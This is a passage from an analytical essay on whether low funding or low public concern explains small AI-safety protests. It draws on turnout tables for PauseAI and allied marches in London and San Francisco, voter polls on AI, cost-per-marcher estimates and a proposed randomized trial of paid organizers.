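| Pollsters ask people what matters most to them | Many people rank AI highly | Few people do |

Low funding and low public concern could both explain small AI protests. Turnout is roughly the number of people who care, times the share an organizer reaches, times the share of those reached who come. If 100,000 people in a city care about AI risk, a group reaches 2% of them, and 5% of those come, the protest has 100 marchers. Doubling either the number who care or the group's reach would bring 200. For a donor in that city, knowing which is cheaper to change would be more useful than knowing which is the real cause.

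### Turnout before and after the 2025 grant

The Future of Life Institute reportedly gave PauseAI Global about €423,000 in 2025. Some of that money may well have reached London, because PauseAI Global was paying PauseAI UK's costs. Before June 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug drew about 300. In November, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far, with around 1,000 people, according to Mills.

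| 2026 protest | Day | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, February 28 (PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug) | Saturday | About 300 |
| San Francisco, March (Stop the AI Race) | Saturday | 150 to 200 |
| San Francisco, September 17 (Stop the AI Race) | Thursday | About 24 |
| San Francisco, October 20 (Irreplaceable) | Tuesday | About 24 |
| London, November 21 (PauseAI) | Saturday | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
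| London, December 5 (Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug) | Saturday | Hundreds |

Bigger marches followed the money, as the supply-side explanation predicts, but other things changed at the same time. Pull The Plug brought roughly half of the February crowd, so PauseAI's own turnout was nearer 150. AI systems also became much more capable, which gave people more reason to worry. And PauseAI UK had already grown from two protesters in 2023 to a few dozen without a grant of this size.

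The head counts are also rough, because people come and go during a march and nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Pull The Plug put the February crowd at 500, while Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, estimated 300 and called his figure highly uncertain.

A London protest in February 2025 was unusually small, and Miller says this was because he was busy and put far less work into it than into the others. In his experience, turnout always rises with the amount of organizing. Since the city and the public were the same, this is better evidence for the supply-side explanation than the year-to-year growth. But it is only one protest, explained by its own organizer, and organizers may also work hardest on marches they already expect to be big.

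### Cities with and without organizers

London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, according to Miller, and it has two paid PauseAI staff. He concedes that many other things could explain why its protests are larger, including that Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and hundreds of AI safety researchers live in the city.

San Francisco is a reasonable comparison because at least as many people work on AI there as in London. Its largest AI safety march drew nearly 200 people, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), or about 150, according to a participant's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. So London's February march was between one and a half and two times as large, or about the same size if we count only PauseAI's half of it.

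That participant thought nearly everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going, despite people's work on flyers and promotion. Most of the marchers already believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone, but they had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. The participant guessed that the timing and branding made the difference. If so, the earlier protests had missed people who were willing to march, and a different campaign brought them out.

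PauseAI US has dozens of volunteer-led groups, but comparing towns that have a group with towns that don't wouldn't reliably show whether the groups make protests bigger. Groups form where people are already interested, so a town with a group would probably have a bigger protest even if the group did nothing.

The small turnout at Irreplaceable's walkout is harder to explain by low funding. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, even though the campaign had paid staff. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* also lists 18 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. Most of these partners come from outside AI safety and already have their own supporters.

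A partner may have only lent its name, and many people can't leave work on a Tuesday. The San Francisco rally was also one of many. If the walkout drew two dozen people at each of 50 sites, about 1,200 took part, more than at any single march in the table. Confirming that would require head counts from the other sites.

### Cost per participant

We can divide a group's spending by its turnout in several ways, and the answers differ by a factor of 20.

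| Spending | Participants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's whole budget from 2023 to mid-2026, about $600,000 | 300 in London in February 2026 | $2,000 |
| One year of PauseAI UK, about $130,000 | The same 300 | $430 |
| One year of PauseAI UK, about $130,000 | 1,300 at the February and November marches | $100 |

The first row attributes the cost of PauseAI's work in more than 15 countries over three years to the London marchers. The last row uses the higher count for November and leaves out anything PauseAI Global spent on the march. No row shows Pull The Plug's share of the February costs.

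An average is also a poor guide to what more money would buy. If 200 of the 300 February marchers would have come without paid staff, PauseAI UK's $130,000 brought out 100 extra people, at $1,300 each. If none would have come without paid staff, it brought out all 300, at about $430 each. We don't know which is closer to the truth.

The groups also spend money on other work. In the year before the February march, PauseAI UK ran two conferences and published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind that more than 60 British politicians signed. A group that put all its money into one big march would look more efficient by this measure but might have less influence.

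### The surge in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 9 comes closest to a natural experiment. For the next three weeks, PauseAI Global had far more attention but no known new grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) didn't announce its large grant to the group until September 30.

Tens of thousands of people signed up, and Miller told Foot that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". No grant can explain those sign-ups, so they are the best evidence that demand matters. They also fit Miller's view that progress in AI will do more than anything else to make PauseAI grow.

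The evidence on turnout is mixed. PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street six days after Coxon's announcement, but no head count is available. Two days later, Stop the AI Race rallied in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. About two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The campaign had drawn at least six times as many people in the city in March, before the surge.

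A Thursday morning rally can't be fairly compared with a Saturday march that organizers had promoted for weeks. But if concern alone were enough to draw large crowds, we would expect more than 24 people in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, in the same month that the risk of human extinction from AI was widely covered in the news.

The November march shows more of an effect. Miller has estimated that PauseAI's protests double in size about every seven months, though he warned against taking the exact number seriously. At that rate, a march of 300 in late February would grow to about 710 by November 21. A turnout of 1,000 would be about 40% above the trend, but one in the "hundreds" could be no higher than the trend. The SFF grant also came seven weeks before the march, so even a real increase might not be due to Coxon alone.

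Few of the new supporters marched in either case. If 20,000 people signed up and all 1,000 November marchers were among them, 5% of the new supporters marched. The true share must be lower, because some marchers had been involved for years. Many of the new supporters lived too far from London to come.

Perhaps most new supporters never wanted to do more than sign up, but PauseAI had far too few staff to find out. An organizer who phoned 30 of them every working day would need more than two and a half years to call 20,000.

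In June, da Rui and Fournes had warned of this problem, arguing that a group can use a sudden rush of people into a movement only if it has built its organization beforehand. They called such a rush a "moment of the whirlwind," a phrase from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. The rush came in September, when their group was weeks from running out of money. Their argument implies that funding is most valuable just before demand rises, when protests are still small and funding them looks least worthwhile.

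How much the new supporters donated is still unknown, so that part of the test has to wait for the groups' accounts.

### How much AI matters to voters

Polls about whether people worry about AI give a very different impression from polls about what they care about most. In September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% called that outcome almost certain.

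The Argument (2026), an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered US voters in late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves only about 2% of voters who both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. People who expected extinction were hardly any more likely to rank AI that high (about 7%) than everyone else (roughly 5%). This is strong evidence for the demand-side explanation, and it suggests that persuading more people of the danger may not be enough to get them to march.

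AI also ranks below everyday concerns in other polls. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October. In a survey covered by Gizmodo, AI came 29th out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

AI looks more important when polls ask about it differently. In the midterm exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Voters in an exit poll can call many issues major, while respondents to The Argument's poll could choose only two. Asking about the next five years also favors problems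 that people expect to get worse.

Attitudes may have changed since The Argument's poll, which came before the Hugging Face attack in July and Coxon's resignation. In late November, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours thought AI still wasn't extremely important to most people (*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 2026). He expects future AI incidents to raise concern suddenly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that an issue's rank among the public's problems affects policy, so how important people consider AI matters for more than protests.

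But low priority doesn't explain why the crowds are this small. The United States has more than 170 million registered voters, so 2% of them is over 3 million people. In Europe, 6% to 7% of people join a lawful demonstration in a given year. If Americans are similar, about 200,000 of those 3 million protest about something each year. The San Francisco Bay Area has a little over 2% of the US population, so its share would be 4,000 to 5,000 protesters, more than 20 times the turnout at its largest AI safety march.

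This is a crude estimate. Those people also had another top issue, and their one protest of the year may have been about that. Still, AI safety groups in the Bay Area could probably grow several times over without changing anyone's mind about AI. Organizers could test this cheaply by asking a sample of worried residents whether they had heard about the March event. If most had not, reach was a serious limit, but if most had heard about it and stayed home, more organizing would help much less.

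### Data centers, jobs and other grievances

Many people object to AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community. In October 2025, 72% of Americans said they were concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41% were very or extremely concerned (AP-NORC, 2025). The share of US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

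A planned data center, like the waste incinerator in Klandermans's example, gives residents an obvious opponent. They also know which officials can reject it, so they know what would count as winning. Someone who fears extinction from AI has to hope that a march in one city will influence governments and companies around the world.

AI safety funders aren't known to have put much money into local campaigns against data centers. If these campaigns regularly bring out more people than PauseAI does, AI safety grants aren't necessary for mobilizing people about AI. The participant in the San Francisco march guessed that protests over data centers had been larger. Testing this would require head counts from planning meetings and local rallies, because people who oppose data centers in a poll may not attend either.

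A crowded planning meeting wouldn't prove that organizing is unimportant, because a campaign without grants can still be well organized. Neighbors often know each other already, and they may have churches, unions or residents' associations to spread the word.

The London march on December 5, which focused on data centers and the power of technology companies, is a good example. Extinction Rebellion has years of experience with marches. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, which made it easier to recruit through existing networks.

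That march drew hundreds of people, while PauseAI's march two weeks earlier drew at least hundreds and possibly 1,000. In February, PauseAI and Pull The Plug had brought roughly equal numbers of people. So in London, marches about present-day harms haven't drawn clearly bigger crowds than marches about extinction. More people may be concerned about data centers, but those who fear for their lives may be more willing to march.

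A funder that wants large protests could pay for campaigns about jobs or data centers, but the protesters might not support AI safety groups' goals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who misunderstand the situation would overwhelm an alliance with such campaigns, citing the dispute over data centers' water use. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, thinks experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

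### The feedback problem

Donors may see small protests as a sign that protest doesn't work. Without their money, groups can't hire organizers, so the protests stay small. The "scarcity mindset" that Gates describes is part of this cycle, because groups that attempt less have less to show the next donor.

According to Transformer, Holly Elmore said on a podcast in 2024 that PauseAI US's protests were often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Her explanation is partly about low interest in protesting rather than low funding. It also implies that a group has to recruit outside the AI safety community, and Elmore wanted paid staff to coordinate volunteers for this work. Grantmakers mostly come from the AI safety community, so they may share its dislike of protest and be slow to fund the staff who could recruit other people.

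The San Francisco march suggests that this dislike can change, since most of the crowd came from the group Elmore had in mind. But that group is small, and a movement that relied on it would soon stop growing.

Skeptics answer that protests are small because the issue doesn't suit a mass movement. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a broad movement would probably fall back on simplistic messages and push for unworkable policies. He also worries that serious AI safety organizations would lose credibility by association with protesters who look like cranks. On this view, more funding would produce a larger movement that does more harm. Skeptics can also argue that a cause with enough support will find resources without grants, citing the US civil rights movement, which grew before it received much foundation money.

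They disagree about how many people each dollar of organizing brings out. Suppose 100 people march and donors then give $500 per marcher, or $50,000. If every $1,000 of organizing brings out one person, the next march has 50 people, the one after that has 25, and the group fades away. If every $1,000 brings out three people, the marches grow to 150 and then 225.

Because of the loop between funding and turnout, both growth and decline can reinforce themselves. A single large grant would solve the problem if the group kept growing afterwards, but it might only delay the decline. We can't tell which would happen just from knowing that the loop exists. We would need to know how many extra people each additional dollar brings out, which the cost per participant doesn't measure.

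There is also little direct evidence that low turnout has discouraged funders, though it may have. They have rarely said why they turned protest groups down, and the known reasons for refusing similar groups were mostly about political skill, tax status or reputation.

### Other limits on growth

PauseAI UK has less volunteer time than its sign-ups suggest, and money can't buy more of it. By Miller's estimate in 2026, before the surge, about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps another 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. If those 20 gave four hours each, they contributed 80 hours a month, about half of one full-time job. One more full-time employee would have added about twice as many hours.

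Miller also gave PauseAI UK, with the funding and staff it had, about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world. He thought ten staff would raise that to about 50%. He counted volunteers as dedicated if they gave five hours a month, including time at protests.

He was raising money at the time, and 10,000 is about 500 times the number of volunteers then working regularly behind the scenes. If that number doubled every seven months, it would take more than five years to reach 10,000. But his estimates fairly summarize a moderate supply-side view. He thinks AI progress will drive most of the growth, and that five times as many staff would make success two and a half times as likely, which would still leave a 50% chance of failure.

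Turnout also depends on the message. PauseAI UK keeps its name and main demand focused on future AI, partly so that people who become frightened of it will find the group when they search online. It also talks about job losses and autonomous weapons, which more people find easy to picture. The marchers in San Francisco asked each company to pause only if all the other leading companies did too, which may appeal to people who would reject a demand for one company to stop alone. Changing a slogan costs almost nothing, so if the right message could double turnout, a lack of money isn't what has kept these protests small.

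Some activists think size is the wrong aim. After a small, brief PauseAI protest frustrated him, Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. One person on hunger strike can get more coverage than 50 people with signs, but few people are willing to do it. Trazzi later helped organize the San Francisco march, so he evidently sees a use for crowds too.

A sudden increase in money, such as PauseAI Global's 2026 grant from SFF, could also be hard to use well. If the group hires five organizers at once, its few experienced staff will spend months training them, and turnout might fall for a while. A funder that looked at the results after six months could wrongly conclude that money doesn't help. Gates also says that money takes a while to reach groups and longer to have any effect.

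### A trial that could separate the explanations

A funder could test whether low funding keeps AI protests small by paying for organizers in randomly chosen cities. It might pair up 40 medium-sized cities that have no paid AI organizer, matching them on population, number of students and number of PauseAI sign-ups. A coin toss would decide which city in each pair got an organizer. The cities should be far enough apart that people wouldn't travel from one to a protest in another.

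Protests would then take place in all 40 cities on the same Saturday, with the same demand and the same online invitation. Volunteers would run the event in the cities without an organizer. People who didn't know which cities had an organizer would count the crowds from photographs taken at a set time. In a short poll, residents of each city would say whether they had heard about the protest and how they ranked AI among their concerns.

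Twenty full-time organizers would cost $1.74 million a year at PauseAI US's average budgeted salary of $87,000. That is almost as much as the protest groups' known funding for 2026. Employing twenty organizers half-time for six months would cost about $435,000, less than 0.1% of what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

The trial could still miss a modest effect. If protests without an organizer averaged 20 people and typically varied by about 20 from one city to another, 40 cities would be enough to reliably detect a rise to about 38, but not a rise to 25. Carefully pairing cities would help somewhat. The trial would also need competent organizers, because hiring 20 bad ones could produce no effect even if good ones would increase turnout.

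In a cheaper trial, PauseAI could take 10,000 people who recently signed up as supporters and live near a planned march, choose half at random and have an organizer phone them. At ten minutes a call, the work would take one person about five months and cost around $35,000 in salary. If 3% of the people called came to the march, compared with 2% of the others, the trial would probably detect the difference. The calls would then have brought 50 extra marchers, at $700 each. Unlike the earlier figures for cost per participant, this one would count only people who came because of the spending.

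The phone trial would test whether organizers can turn supporters into marchers, and the city trial would test whether they can also find new supporters. Measuring long-term growth would take longer, so the researchers should count turnout again a year after the funding ends.

Another event like Coxon's resignation during the city trial would make the results much more informative. If crowds grew by the same amount in every city, that would mean demand had been the main limit. If they grew mostly in the cities with organizers, low funding would explain a good deal of why AI protests have been so small.
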